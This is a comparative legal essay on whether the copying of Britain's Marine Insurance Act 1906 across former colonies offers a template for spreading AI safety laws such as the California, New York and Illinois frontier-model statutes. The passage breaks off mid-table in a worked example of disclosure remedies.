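# Model Laws and AI Safety Standards: Is the Marine Insurance Act 1906 a Template?

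## What does it mean to spread a rule by copying a statute?

The Marine Insurance Act 1906 is a British statute on contracts that insure ships and cargo against loss at sea. Its author, Sir Mackenzie Chalmers, was a civil servant and judge who drafted several of Britain's commercial statutes. The Act came into force on 1 January 1907, and other jurisdictions then copied it. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Review of the Marine Insurance Act 1909* (2001) lists New Zealand, Canada, Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and India among the places whose law follows the British Act in most or all significant respects. Australia's 1909 Act was at first virtually identical to the British one.

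Several jurisdictions share the British Act's wording. The Act opens by defining marine insurance as "a contract whereby the insurer undertakes to indemnify the assured" against marine losses. The same sentence appears in the Irish Statute Book's *Marine Insurance Act, 1906*, New Zealand's *Marine Insurance Act 1907*, Nigeria's *Marine Insurance Act* and Manitoba's statute. Singapore's *Marine Insurance Act 1906* even keeps the British title and year.

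Rules on the safety of advanced AI have had no such single source. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois each signed a law on the most capable models. The European Union has its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details, and the companies that build the models publish their own safety documents. Could governments still copy a single AI safety text, as they copied Chalmers's, and what would happen to the copies when the original had to change?

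### Codifying acts, model laws and transplants

A codifying act restates existing judge-made law in one statute and is meant to leave that law unchanged. Merkin and Derrington, in *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, describe Chalmers's statutes as an attempt to reproduce the effect of 150 years of judicial decisions.

A model law is a text offered to legislatures to enact as their own law, with no treaty obligation to do so. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its first, on commercial arbitration, in 1985. UNCITRAL recommends model laws when states will want to adapt the text to local requirements or when strict uniformity is unnecessary, but it encourages states to change as little as possible. Parliament passed the 1906 Act for the United Kingdom, and legislatures elsewhere copied it, so it was not a model law in this sense.

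UNCITRAL also describes "preventive" harmonization, which means agreeing on principles for a new subject before national laws diverge. Its example is electronic commerce. A common AI safety text would belong in this category, unlike the Marine Insurance Act, in which Chalmers codified rules that courts and merchants had followed for generations.

Lawyers also distinguish default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, from mandatory rules, which the parties cannot contract out of. The 1906 Act has both. Under the Act, every voyage policy includes a promise that the ship is seaworthy, but the insurer and shipowner may agree to change or drop it. A policy for someone with no insurable interest, meaning nothing to lose if the ship sinks, is void whatever the parties agree. Default rules are comparatively safe to copy, since local traders who dislike an imported one can contract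 out of it. The duties in AI safety laws are mandatory. A developer owes its incident reports to the state, so no contract with a customer can waive them.

A legal transplant is a rule or statute moved from one legal system into another. The legal historian Alan Watson popularised the term in 1974, and it covers everything from heavily rewritten borrowings to verbatim adoption, which means enacting another jurisdiction's text with no change of substance. The legal theorist Twining has set out the assumptions that usually come with the idea, which are that there is an identifiable exporter and importer, that governments are the main agents, that enactment happens at a particular moment, and that the rule keeps its identity afterwards. The Marine Insurance Act fits the first three unusually well but the last less well. Merkin and Derrington call the legislation "much the same" across the countries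 that adopted it, but they also report "variations of substance". AI safety rules fit even the first two assumptions badly, because they have several exporters and companies do much of the spreading.

### Other routes to common rules

Legislatures can end up with the same rule without copying one another's statutes, and firms can end up following the same rule without any legislature having planned it. Four other routes matter here:

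- A treaty binds every state that ratifies it to a common text, as the 1980 United Nations convention on the international sale of goods does.
- A technical standard is a specification that an expert body publishes for firms to follow, such as ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems.
- Preemption is the displacement of US state law by federal law, and a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would do this to state AI laws for three years.
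- Firms may apply the strictest market's rules everywhere, which is what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) has in mind in calling the laws of three states a "de facto national compliance standard".

According to UNCITRAL, international conventions suit cases where states want a high degree of uniformity, and they leave little room for local adjustment. Marine insurance has one of the most widely copied statutes in commercial law, and that statute spread without an international agreement. Some ninety years after it was passed, in 1998, the Comité Maritime International, a federation of national maritime law associations, held a symposium in Oslo on whether to support a convention or a model law for marine insurance. The federation's president, Patrick Griggs, concluded that neither was achievable or desirable, as the Australian Law Reform Commission recounts.

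Preemption can impose uniformity quickly, but only inside one federation, and the federal text need not resemble the state texts it displaces. A Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws and go beyond disclosure by imposing a duty of care on AI firms and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

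The strictest-market route depends on how much business a firm would lose by staying away. Lawmakers in Illinois put the combined share of California, New York and Illinois at roughly 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois, and few developers could give that up. The best-known version of the argument is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the way EU rules spread through companies that want to sell in Europe. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives good reasons to doubt that this effect explains why AI safety rules are alike. The computing threshold in most of the American state bills comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued before the EU had finished its AI Act. CSIS instead describes coevolution, in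 which the texts grew alike because the same companies, academics and campaign groups advised lawmakers in several places over the same two years.

### What an AI safety standard contains

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though the exact definition depends on the law. Legislators usually set the threshold by the computing power used in training. The Illinois law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Few companies meet any of these definitions. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms that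 the Illinois law covers, and CSIS adds Google DeepMind and Meta to the companies whose views regulators hear everywhere.

The central duty is to have a safety framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Typically the developer decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, such as expert-level help with making a biological weapon. It then assesses risk by testing each new model for those capabilities, and it commits to particular safeguards for a model that has them. It also describes how it protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. CSIS found four duties in all nine of the texts it compared: writing such a framework, publishing it (often with redactions), assessing risks and reducing them. Most of the laws also require developers to report serious incidents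 to the authorities. The ordinary deadline is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, according to Levi and colleagues. Fewer laws require an outside audit. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, but legislators in California and New York considered compulsory outside evaluation and removed it before their bills became law.

These duties are largely procedural. A statute of this type requires a developer to set and publish danger thresholds, but leaves most of the choice of thresholds to the developer. Two companies could both comply while stopping at quite different points. A legislature that copies the statute therefore copies the duty to have a framework. If the contents of the frameworks converge, it will be for some other reason.

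### Spread among governments and spread among developers

Common AI safety rules can spread from government to government or from developer to developer. Spread between governments most resembles what happened with the 1906 Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), for example, describes the Illinois law as modelled substantially on those of California and New York. Among developers, twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of this work was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

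Marine insurance rules have also spread in both ways. Japan never copied the 1906 Act, but its insurers base their standard clauses on the London market's, and English law reached them through those clauses, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission. UNCITRAL makes the same distinction in its own work. It writes model laws and conventions for states to adopt, and separate texts, such as its arbitration rules, for private parties to write into their contracts.

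The two kinds of spread produce obligations of different strength. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only vetted organisations access to its Mythos model, and declined to release it to the public, because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. That was consistent with the Seoul commitments. But CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled the decision, and another company might have decided differently. Even if a voluntary norm spreads to every developer in the world, a developer with a strong commercial reason to ignore it can still do so.

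Company practice and legislation also influence each other. In 2025 Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework addressed to legislators, and the state bills that became law were the modest ones that stayed close to what the leading companies already did. This faintly resembles codification, with company practice in place of decided cases.

### Four questions for the comparison

Whether the 1906 Act is a useful precedent for AI depends on whether its content was settled, whether its adopters wanted the same thing, whether courts could apply the text without a regulator, and how often it needed to change.

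According to an account quoted by the Australian Law Reform Commission, marine insurers had by 1906 used one standard policy for over 200 years, and its wording had been through thousands of court cases. Chalmers therefore had plenty to restate, whereas the drafters of AI laws have only a few years of company practice, and not everyone thinks well of it. CSIS cites ratings in which SaferAI judged risk management weak or very weak at every company it examined, with the best scoring 34%. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting problem as an evidence dilemma, because legislators who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Copying a statute makes acting early riskier, because a mistake in the original is repeated in every copy.

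A marine insurer in Sydney or Singapore sells to customers abroad and wants them to know how a local court will read the policy. Following the British text served that purpose almost regardless of its content. Governments that regulate AI agree less about the aim. The American state laws concentrate on mass casualties and very large financial losses, while the EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind before Illinois passed one.

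The analogy may be weakest on the question of regulators. When a ship sinks and the insurer refuses to pay, the shipowner has a strong reason to sue, and an ordinary commercial court can decide the case by applying the Act, so a country that copied it needed little besides courts. The people whom a dangerous AI model might injure usually have no contract with its developer and no way of knowing beforehand that anything is wrong. The Illinois law therefore sends incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and only the attorney general can sue to enforce it, for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Another country could easily copy those clauses, but it would still need an office whose staff could read the reports and tell a good safety framework from a poor one.

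AI legislators expect their laws to need revision much sooner than the Marine Insurance Act 1906 did. Luxford's *The Marine Insurance Act*, a paper by an Australian lawyer written some ninety years after the original, began by asserting that few pieces of legislation had stood the test of time so well. Britain had by then made only minor amendments, and it left the core duties of insurer and insured alone until 2012 and 2015. By contrast, the Illinois law requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and CSIS warns that the computing thresholds may go out of date, either because models above the line prove harmless or because smaller, more efficient ones become dangerous. A legislature that borrows such a text has to decide whether to adopt only the version in force that day or to follow later amendments as well.

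## Why was the Marine Insurance Act 1906 copied, and how closely?

Chalmers drafted the Act so that Parliament would find as little as possible in it to argue about. It was the last of his three big commercial codes, after one on bills of exchange (written orders to pay money, such as cheques) in 1882 and one on the sale of goods in 1893. *The Marine Insurance Act 1906* (Bennett 2006), an article for the Act's centenary, describes his method. Chalmers set down the law as the courts had left it. He filled gaps in the cases by drawing on commercial practice or foreign law, or by taking a precedent one logical step further, and he chose between conflicting decisions. He did not propose improvements or try to answer questions that nobody had litigated. Members of either House could add those while the bill was before Parliament.

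The sale of goods code shows how codification changed the authority of earlier cases. Chalmers drafted the bill in 1888 and published its clauses in 1890 as propositions in a textbook, with commentary on the decisions behind them. At that stage, a proposition was law only if it summed up the decisions correctly. Parliament enacted the clauses in 1893, and the following year Chalmers pointed out that an old decision was now law only if it followed from the Act. A foreign legislature that copied one of his codes therefore got the conclusions of English case law in a form ready to enact.

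Chalmers considered a field of law "ripe for codification" only once its principles were well settled and new decisions were, for the most part, "mere illustrations of accepted general rules". Bennett warns against reading this as praise for the rules. The codifiers wanted to spare merchants the expense of going to court to find out what the law was, and they kept to existing law because Parliament was unlikely to pass anything more ambitious. Earlier attempts to codify criminal law and partnership had run into difficulty because their promoters also tried to improve the law.

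Lord Herschell, the lawyer and politician who introduced the Marine Insurance Bill in the House of Lords, drew on this experience in his advice to Chalmers. Chalmers recalled him saying that a codifying bill should at first "simply reproduce the existing law, however defective". Parliament could easily fix glaring defects afterwards, and supporters could drop any amendment that met resistance without losing the bill. But when a bill set out to change the law, "every clause is looked at askance". AI safety bills cannot avoid such scrutiny, because most of their duties are new. Legislators in California and New York reduced it by removing compulsory outside evaluation, which is consistent with Herschell's advice.

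Herschell was relying on Parliament to correct defects in the code later, but a colony that had already copied the code would keep them until its own legislature acted.

### From New Zealand in 1907 to Canada in 1993

Colonial legislatures were copying Chalmers's work well before he finished his last code. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, Herschell told the Lords in August 1888 that more than one colony had adopted the bills of exchange code, then six years old. Hansard also records that he repeated this in May 1889 and added that there was a proposal to introduce a similar measure in the United States.

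The British Act received royal assent on 21 December 1906. New Zealand's version received assent less than a year later, on 9 November 1907, and came into force on 1 January 1908. Australia's *Marine Insurance Act 1909* followed on 11 November 1909 and took effect on 1 July 1910. India and Hong Kong passed their versions in the early 1960s.

Singapore's statute is dated 12 November 1993, 28 years after independence, but it did not introduce new law. Singapore was a British colony until 1959. Song explains in *Singapore Law and Practice* that it inherited the English common law tradition and that some English statutes, including the Marine Insurance Act, continued to apply there. The 1993 text made the Act a Singapore statute. It even kept the British statement of purpose, "to codify the law relating to marine insurance", although that law had been codified since 1906.

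Canada has both provincial and federal marine insurance statutes. Provinces such as British Columbia and Manitoba have copies of the 1906 Act that stay close to the British wording. The federal parliament passed its own Marine Insurance Act, which received assent on 6 May 1993, and its drafters reworded the text.

The adoptions therefore span 86 years. A few jurisdictions enacted the text at once, while others first applied English law in some other form for decades.

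### How close the copies are

Legislators in New Zealand, Australia and Singapore kept the British Act's 37-word definition of marine insurance word for word. New Zealand's version has a dash where the British one has a comma, and Singapore's has one fewer comma.

The copies vary more in the section on utmost good faith. Under section 17 of the original Act, marine insurance is a contract "based upon the utmost good faith", and if either party falls short of that standard, the other may avoid the contract, which means cancelling it from the beginning. The Irish Statute Book carries this text because Ireland was part of the United Kingdom in 1906, but Britain removed the right to avoid from its own section 17 in August 2016. Australia enacted the original wording unchanged. British Columbia's version, from the province's Queen's Printer, has "on" instead of "upon" and "is" instead of "be".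 New Zealand left the section out, and its provisions on disclosure begin with the next British section, under which the assured must tell the insurer every material circumstance.

| | Britain, 1906 | New Zealand, 1907 | Australia, 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of marine insurance | Section 1 | Section 2, same words | Section 7, same words |
| Utmost good faith | Section 17 | Absent from the provisions on disclosure | Section 23, same words |
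| Duty of the assured to disclose | Section 18 | Section 18, grammar lightly modernised | Section 24 |
| Exact compliance with warranties | Section 33 | Section 34, grammar lightly modernised | Section 39 |

New Zealand's omission of section 17 could matter to a policyholder, because that section applies to "either party", including insurers, whereas the detailed duties of disclosure fall on the assured and the assured's agent. A New Zealander who accused an insurer of bad faith would have had to look for a duty of good faith in judge-made law.

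Australia's section numbers differ from Britain's because the Australian drafters moved the definitions and the clause preserving the common law to the front of the Act. Chalmers had put them at the end. To find the Australian counterpart of a British section, a reader adds six to its number. The drafters also printed the number of the British source in the margin beside nearly every section, so an Australian lawyer could go straight to the English decisions on it. In the Laws of Nigeria the numbers are two higher than Britain's, and Singapore kept the British numbers. New Zealand's numbers don't differ from Britain's by a fixed amount, because its drafters rearranged several sections.

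Most of the substantive differences concern local taxes, courts or constitutions. New Zealand's Act fines any insurer or agent £100 for taking a premium and failing to issue a stamped policy within thirty days. The same fine applies to paying a claim on an unstamped policy. The stamp showed that someone had paid the tax on the document. Section 6 of Australia's Act excludes insurance that an Australian state provides, unless it extends beyond that state's borders, because the Australian constitution limits federal power over insurance in the same way.

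The three countries also had different rules for an agreement that the parties had never put into a formal policy. In Britain it was inadmissible as evidence. In Australia it was inadmissible only in an action to recover a loss, and in New Zealand nobody could bring an action on it. An insurer who had promised cover informally might therefore face slightly different risks in each country, although all three legislatures plainly worked from the same document.

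The Australian state of New South Wales deliberately made similar cuts to another of Chalmers's codes in its *Sale of Goods Bill, 1922*. According to the government memorandum accompanying it, the bill "virtually adopts" the British code of 1893 but omits whatever was not "applicable or apt for New South Wales". The omissions included the references to Scotland and the rule of market overt, an old English rule that protected people who bought stolen goods in an open market.

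Canada's federal drafters, by contrast, changed the words but kept the rule. The "assured" becomes the "insured", and the definitions give a French equivalent for each term. A contract is still made when the insurer accepts the proposal, whether or not the insurer has issued a policy, and a party may still prove the date from the slip, the short note that brokers and underwriters use to record a deal. Canada would therefore score low in a word-by-word comparison and New Zealand would score high, even though New Zealand moved further from British law on utmost good faith and informal agreements than its wording suggests.

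Australia and New Zealand copied the commercial core of the Act almost verbatim, including what counts as marine insurance, who may insure, what the assured must disclose, and what happens after a breach of warranty. Whole statutes were not copied verbatim, and the claim that the Act spread without national variation is wrong. Merkin and Derrington's phrase, "variations of substance", describes the texts more accurately. These variations are few, and a shipowner could spend a whole career without encountering one.

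### The American exception

The United States never enacted the Act, although its marine insurance law had the same origin. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wilburn Boat Co. v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Co.* (1955), concerned a small houseboat. The Wilburns, merchants in Denison, Texas, bought it to carry paying passengers on Lake Texoma, where it burned at its mooring. The insurer refused to pay. The policy contained warranties, which are strict promises by the policyholder, that the owners would use the boat only for private pleasure and would not sell, pledge or hire it out without the insurer's written consent. The lower courts found that the Wilburns had broken these promises, although nobody knew what had started the fire.

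The Wilburns would probably have lost under the 1906 Act and its copies, unless the insurer had waived the breach. In New Zealand's wording, a warranty "must be exactly complied with, whether material to the risk or not", and a breach releases the insurer from liability for later losses. But under Texas law, a breach was a defence to a fire insurance claim only if it had helped to cause the loss.

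The lower courts had applied the strict rule as part of federal maritime law. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, found that neither Congress nor the courts had established a federal rule on marine insurance warranties. He declined to create one and sent the case back for trial under state law. By then, most states had wholly or partly abandoned the strict rule because they thought it unjust. Some let an insurer forfeit a policy only if the policyholder had acted fraudulently or in bad faith. Others, like Texas, considered whether the breach had contributed to the loss.

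Three justices regretted the loss of uniformity. Justice Stanley Reed, dissenting with Justice Harold Burton, wrote that American admiralty law had come from England and that American judges tended to keep marine insurance law in harmony with English law. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result for a houseboat on a lake but worried about ocean shipping. He asked whether three states' insurance laws would govern a single Lloyd's policy if the liner Queen Mary called at New York, New Orleans and Galveston on one cruise.

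In 1922, after a three-year study, Congress passed an insurance law for the District of Columbia, hoping that states would copy it. The law became known as the Model Marine Insurance Act. A national association of shipowners had objected to a provision on policy forms and conditions, and supported the bill only after that provision was removed. The remaining provisions, as Reed describes them, dealt with organising, taxing and licensing insurance companies, so the law could not have done the job of Chalmers's Act even if every state had adopted it.

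Staring and Waddell, in *Marine Insurance*, found that American law lacked uniformity, or was at risk of losing it, on several central topics, including warranties, good faith and which state's law applies. They proposed ways to reduce the "mischief" that the Wilburn decision had caused. But variation between states gave the Wilburns a chance of payment that the uniform rule would have denied them.

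### What explains the copying?

The Act had several features that made it easy to copy. The United States had most of the same features but no such Act, so the American case helps to distinguish the features that led to copying from those that were merely present.

About 150 years of decided cases led to the Act in Britain, where Herschell would support a codifying bill only if it restated existing law. Those cases had a less direct effect in New Zealand and Australia. Courts there already followed English precedent, so copying the Act required little change to the law, and the stated purpose of New Zealand's Act is to codify the law. But American judges also drew on the English cases, and the United States did not copy the Act, so settled law cannot have been sufficient. It may well have been necessary, because the Act leaves the common law in force wherever the two do not conflict, a clause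 Australia copied as section 4 of its own Act. A country without the common law would have needed something else to fill the gaps.

The Act's default rules help explain why the copies lasted, but it is much harder to show that any legislature copied the Act because of them. Bennett writes that the parties may contract out of the whole Act, even the duty of utmost good faith, apart from a small number of provisions on public policy. Chalmers had in mind a businessman who wanted to be free to make his own contracts and to know clearly which rules would apply if he didn't: "All I want to know is exactly where I am." Rules on outdated practices could fall out of use, and Bennett concluded in 2006 that the Act had not obstructed innovation in the insurance market. A legislature that had copied a poor default rule was therefore under little pressure to repeal it.

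Enforcement by ordinary courts was more a condition for copying the Act than a reason to copy it, since American courts could have applied it too. The involvement of professional parties did not obviously cause the copying, but it may explain why legislatures tolerated rules that attach fixed consequences to a failure regardless of the merits of the case, since underwriters and shipping lines can look after themselves. The Wilburns were also merchants, but with one houseboat and a printed form they were closer to ordinary consumers. American states had softened the law for policyholders like them.

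The London market's influence spread English rules, but it did not need a statute to do so. Japanese insurers adopted those rules through standard clauses, and American judges followed English decisions as a matter of policy. *Reflection on legal transplantation theories* (Wang, 2024) describes how China also formed its marine insurance law by transplanting foreign rules. The market gave countries a reason to want English law, but something else determined whether they adopted it by copying the Act.

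Imperial ties are the most likely reason the Act was copied. New Zealand, Australia, India, Hong Kong, Singapore, Canada and Nigeria had all been under British rule. Herschell's remarks of 1888 and 1889 show that colonial legislatures were already in the habit of enacting Chalmers's codes, and New Zealand enacted this one in less than eleven months. But empire, common law and trade with London arrived in these places together, so we cannot separate their effects by looking at which countries adopted the Act. Britain also could not have compelled Singapore or Canada to legislate in 1993. By then, the lasting effect of empire was on lawyers, who had trained on English cases and owned English textbooks, so the English text was the easiest to keep.

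American federalism is an alternative explanation for the exception. From 1869 until 1944, the Supreme Court treated insurance as a matter for the states and strongly hinted that Congress had no power over it. Australia's constitution gave the federal parliament power over most insurance, so a single act in 1909 applied to the whole country. In the United States, some fifty legislatures would each have had to pass the text. The same applies to AI laws as long as Congress does not preempt state legislation.

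### The same words in different courts

Countries with the same statute have the same law only if their judges interpret it the same way. For the first few decades, a common court helped keep their interpretations consistent. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London heard final appeals from Britain's colonies and many former colonies. Countries left this system one by one, and Singapore ended appeals in the early 1990s.

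British judges could change the effect of a section without anyone amending it. Under the disclosure rules a fact is material if it "would influence the judgment of a prudent insurer" in setting the premium or deciding whether to take the risk, and New Zealand and Australia both enacted that phrase. In 1994 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three to two that a fact is material if a prudent insurer would have weighed it, even if the insurer would then have offered the same terms. All five judges also held that an insurer could avoid the contract only if the non-disclosure had induced it to agree, a requirement that does not appear in the section. The judges had split over the meaning of "influence", and courts in Australia and New Zealand were free to interpret the same word in their own statutes differently.

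The best measurements of what happens to a copied text come from Singapore. *Measuring the Transplantation of English Commercial Law in a Small Jurisdiction* (Chen, 2014) examines which precedents judges cited in the country's insurance judgments from 1965 to 2012, and what the disputes were about. An earlier version, *The Landscape of Singapore's Insurance Contract Law* (Chen, 2012), gives detailed figures up to 2010. Chen recorded every case cited in all 80 judgments that the official law reports index under insurance. The reports' editors label each citation by whether the judge followed the earlier case, distinguished it (set it aside because the facts or the law differed), refused to follow it, overruled it or merely referred to it. Chen used these labels to test how closely Singapore's judges kept to English law.

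The judges cited 512 different cases, of which 363, or 71%, were British and 81 were from Singapore. More than half of the judgments cited no Singapore case. Among insurance cases alone, Britain's share rises to 77% (170 of 221), with 22 from Singapore and only 29 from the rest of the world, which includes all the other countries that copied the Act. Judges in Singapore could have treated Australian, Indian and Canadian decisions as interpretations of their own statute, but they seldom did. To judge by Singapore, countries that share a text may each follow the courts of the country that wrote it and pay little attention to one another.

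Singapore's judges often cited English cases without following them. They followed 30% of the British cases they cited and 27% of the local ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, and most citations were neutral references. A court's seniority mattered more than its country. The judges followed 43% of the decisions they cited from Britain's highest court and the Privy Council, but only about a quarter of those from the English High Court. They never openly refused to follow an English decision. Chen concluded that English dominance is real but weaker than lawyers commonly believe.

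Sixteen of the 80 judgments concerned marine policies, and only seven considered the Marine Insurance Act. Most of the disputed claims depended on what a particular policy covered or excluded, which no statute could settle. Judges who had to interpret a British statute cited an average of 16.6 cases, compared with 5.2 in the other judgments. Part of that gap is probably because those cases were harder, and the sample is small. Still, the figures do not suggest that codifying the law saved Singapore's lawyers much research, which was its purpose.

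In the 2014 article, Chen concluded that courts in small countries can keep a borrowed statute up to date only if litigants bring them enough cases. Singapore's law reports contained fewer than two insurance judgments a year. Without enough cases, the local law may stay the same while English judges develop theirs, and the two countries will then have different law under identical sections, though neither chose this. Chen did not expect the courts to solve the problem and argued that Singapore's legislature would have to modernise insurance law. One option was to copy Britain again, since Parliament had by then begun to replace the rules that Singapore had borrowed.

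## What happened to the copies when Britain changed the original?

Chalmers expected Parliament to correct any defects in his code once it was law. Parliament took more than a century to correct the two most criticised defects, which it did in the Insurance Act 2015. *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century* (Davey, 2025) explains that neither Australia nor Singapore had made the same corrections by November 2025. A shipowner who honestly forgets to tell an insurer something may therefore recover part of a claim under English law but nothing under Australian or Singaporean law.

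### The rules on disclosure and warranties

The 1906 text requires the owner to disclose every material fact that the owner knows or ought to know in the ordinary course of business. If the owner leaves one out, the insurer may avoid the whole contract and refuse every claim under it. This applies even to an honest oversight, though an honest owner gets the premium back. Critics complain that the rule encourages what the Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Reforming Insurance Law in Singapore* (2020) calls "underwriting at the claims stage", where the insurer asks few questions when selling the policy and many when a claim arrives. The owner has a matching right to avoid the contract, but it is little use to someone who has lost a ship and wants the insurer to pay for it.

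The rule on warranties is harsher still. Under it, the Wilburns would probably have lost their case over the burnt houseboat. Suppose an owner warrants that an engineer will service the ship's fire extinguishers every January. The engineer comes in February, and in June the ship runs aground. Under the 1906 text, the insurer's liability ends on 31 January, and the late service does not revive it. The owner receives nothing for the grounding, even though servicing the extinguishers on time would not have prevented it. Insurers could also add a "basis of the contract" clause, which turned every answer on the application form into a warranty. In Australia, an organisation of Queensland fishermen complained to the government that insurers were using trivial breaches to reject claims for fishing boats.

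Defenders of the disclosure rule argue that owners know things about their ships that insurers don't. Ships are hard to inspect, and underwriters often have to commit quickly. The Singapore Academy of Law replies that insurers now have data analytics and sometimes understand a risk better than the customer does. That is probably true of whole classes of ship, but as the Australian Law Reform Commission pointed out in an earlier report, an insurer can't learn about the particular risk from statistics. So a duty to disclose still makes sense, but cancelling the whole policy because of an innocent mistake is much harder to justify.

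Insurers also say they seldom enforce these rights in full, as several told the Singapore Academy of Law in 2019. Davey argues that this weakens the case for strict rules, which people defend because they make the law certain. If insurers usually waive a rule, the outcome of a claim depends on a commercial decision in the claims department, so an owner who knows the law still cannot tell whether the insurer will pay.

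### What Britain put in their place

The Insurance Act 2015 took effect in August 2016 and covers all commercial insurance, including marine. A 2012 Act had already relieved consumers of the duty to volunteer information. A business must now make a "fair presentation of the risk". Davey argues that this duty is mostly the old one, better written. The definition of a material fact, for example, is unchanged.

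Under the 2015 Act, an owner who has not disclosed everything still complies by telling the underwriter enough to prompt further questions. This rule is older than Chalmers's Act, although it looks new. The English Court of Appeal had said much the same in a case reported in 1896, when the marine insurance bill was already in draft, but Chalmers did not put it in the text. The colonies therefore copied an incomplete statement of English law, and their lawyers could find the missing part only in the English cases.

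The reform introduced a requirement that policyholders present information in a reasonably clear and accessible way. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that drafted the reform, were worried about policyholders "dumping" huge amounts of undigested data on insurers. Doing so would have satisfied the 1906 text, whose drafter had no reason to anticipate it.

The remedies changed far more than the duty did. An insurer must now show that it would have refused the contract, or insisted on different terms, had it known the truth. What it may then do depends on how the owner behaved and on what the insurer would have done, according to Schedule 1 of the *Insurance Act 2015*:

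- If the owner acted deliberately or recklessly, the insurer may avoid the contract and keep the premium.
- If the owner did not, but the insurer would have refused the business altogether, it may avoid the contract and must return the premium.
- If the insurer would have agreed on different terms, it may treat the contract as though it contained them.
- If it would have charged more, it may reduce the claim in proportion to the premium it lost.

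A breach of warranty now suspends the insurer's liability instead of ending it. In the fire extinguisher example, cover resumes when the engineer arrives in February, and the insurer has to pay for the grounding in June. It would probably have to pay even if the engineer had never come, because a term meant to reduce the risk of fire no longer affects losses of a different kind. Parliament also abolished "basis of the contract" clauses. Commercial parties can still agree to most of the old rules if the policy is clear about it and the insurer points out the change to the customer.

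### Australia's review of 2001

Australia considered similar reforms fourteen years before Britain enacted its own. Its parliament had overhauled most insurance law in the Insurance Contracts Act 1984 but had left marine insurance out. The Australian Law Reform Commission had not examined marine insurance in the inquiry that led to the 1984 Act, reasoning that it had special significance for international trade. By 2001, parliament had amended the Marine Insurance Act only twice, to reflect decimal currency and to remove an index. An official memorandum to a 1997 bill cited "international constraints" as the reason for leaving the Act alone.

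In January 2000 the Attorney-General asked the Commission to review the Act. The terms of reference mentioned the desirability of staying consistent with international practice, and they asked whether any change might put Australian insurers at a competitive disadvantage. The Commission nevertheless recommended substantial reform:

- Warranties would disappear. If an owner broke a term of the policy, the insurer could generally refuse only the losses that the breach had caused.
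- An owner would have to disclose only what the owner knew to be material, or what a reasonable person in the same position would have known to be material.
- An insurer could avoid the contract only for fraud, or if it would otherwise have refused the business.
- The requirement of an insurable interest would go, though insurers objected strongly and the Commission offered a milder alternative.

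The Commission borrowed part of its scheme of remedies from a proposal modelled on Norwegian law, but it kept the structure of the 1909 Act so that foreign practitioners who knew the British text could quickly see what had changed.

Only the Law Council of Australia, which represents lawyers, rejected reform outright, calling it "premature". The Insurance Council of Australia, which represents insurers, accepted that the rules on warranties and disclosure needed work. But insurers wanted to stay close to British law, partly because they pass on some of their risks to reinsurers, often in London. They feared that reinsurers would charge more to cover policies written under an unfamiliar statute, or refuse to cover them.

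The best evidence against this fear came from Australia's own reforms. Insurers told the Commission that premiums rose before the 1984 Act took effect but soon settled at levels not much higher than before. They also reported little disruption when parliament moved pleasure boats into the 1984 regime in 1998. The Commission relied largely on insurers' recollections because it could not get the detailed statistics it requested. But insurers who opposed further change had good reason to report any serious problems. The Commission also found that the uniformity they wished to protect was already incomplete, since courts and legislatures in several countries had changed the law on warranties.

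The Australian Parliament did not enact the disclosure reforms. In 2020 the Singapore Academy of Law reported that avoidance was still the only remedy in Australian marine insurance, and Davey described the same position in 2025. He adds that Australia has not extended its 1984 changes to the marine market, even in a limited form.

### One claim under three sets of rules

Suppose an owner insures a ship for £1,000,000 at a premium of £10,000 and innocently fails to mention a material fact. The insurer would have charged £16,000 on otherwise identical terms if it had known that fact. The ship then sinks for an unrelated reason.

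Under the 1906 text, the insurer may avoid the contract, in which case it pays nothing on the claim and returns the £10,000. Under the 2015 Act, the insurer pays the claim in proportion to the share of the proper premium it received. The owner paid £10,000 of the proper £16,000 premium, or 62.5%, and so recovers £625,000. The official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* give a similar example, in which an insurer charged £10,000 instead of £15,000 and may reduce the claim by a third.

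The Australian figure is an interpretation, because the Commission proposed that an insurer could vary its liability "to reflect the amount of any variation in premium" but gave no formula. It had also reported several objections to reducing claims in proportion, as French law does. The natural reading is that the insurer deducts the missing £6,000 and pays £994,000. If a reasonable owner would not have realised that the fact was material, there would be no breach and the insurer would owe the full million.

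The ranking changes if the undisclosed fact caused the loss:

| | Fact unrelated to the loss | Fact caused the loss |
|---|---|---|
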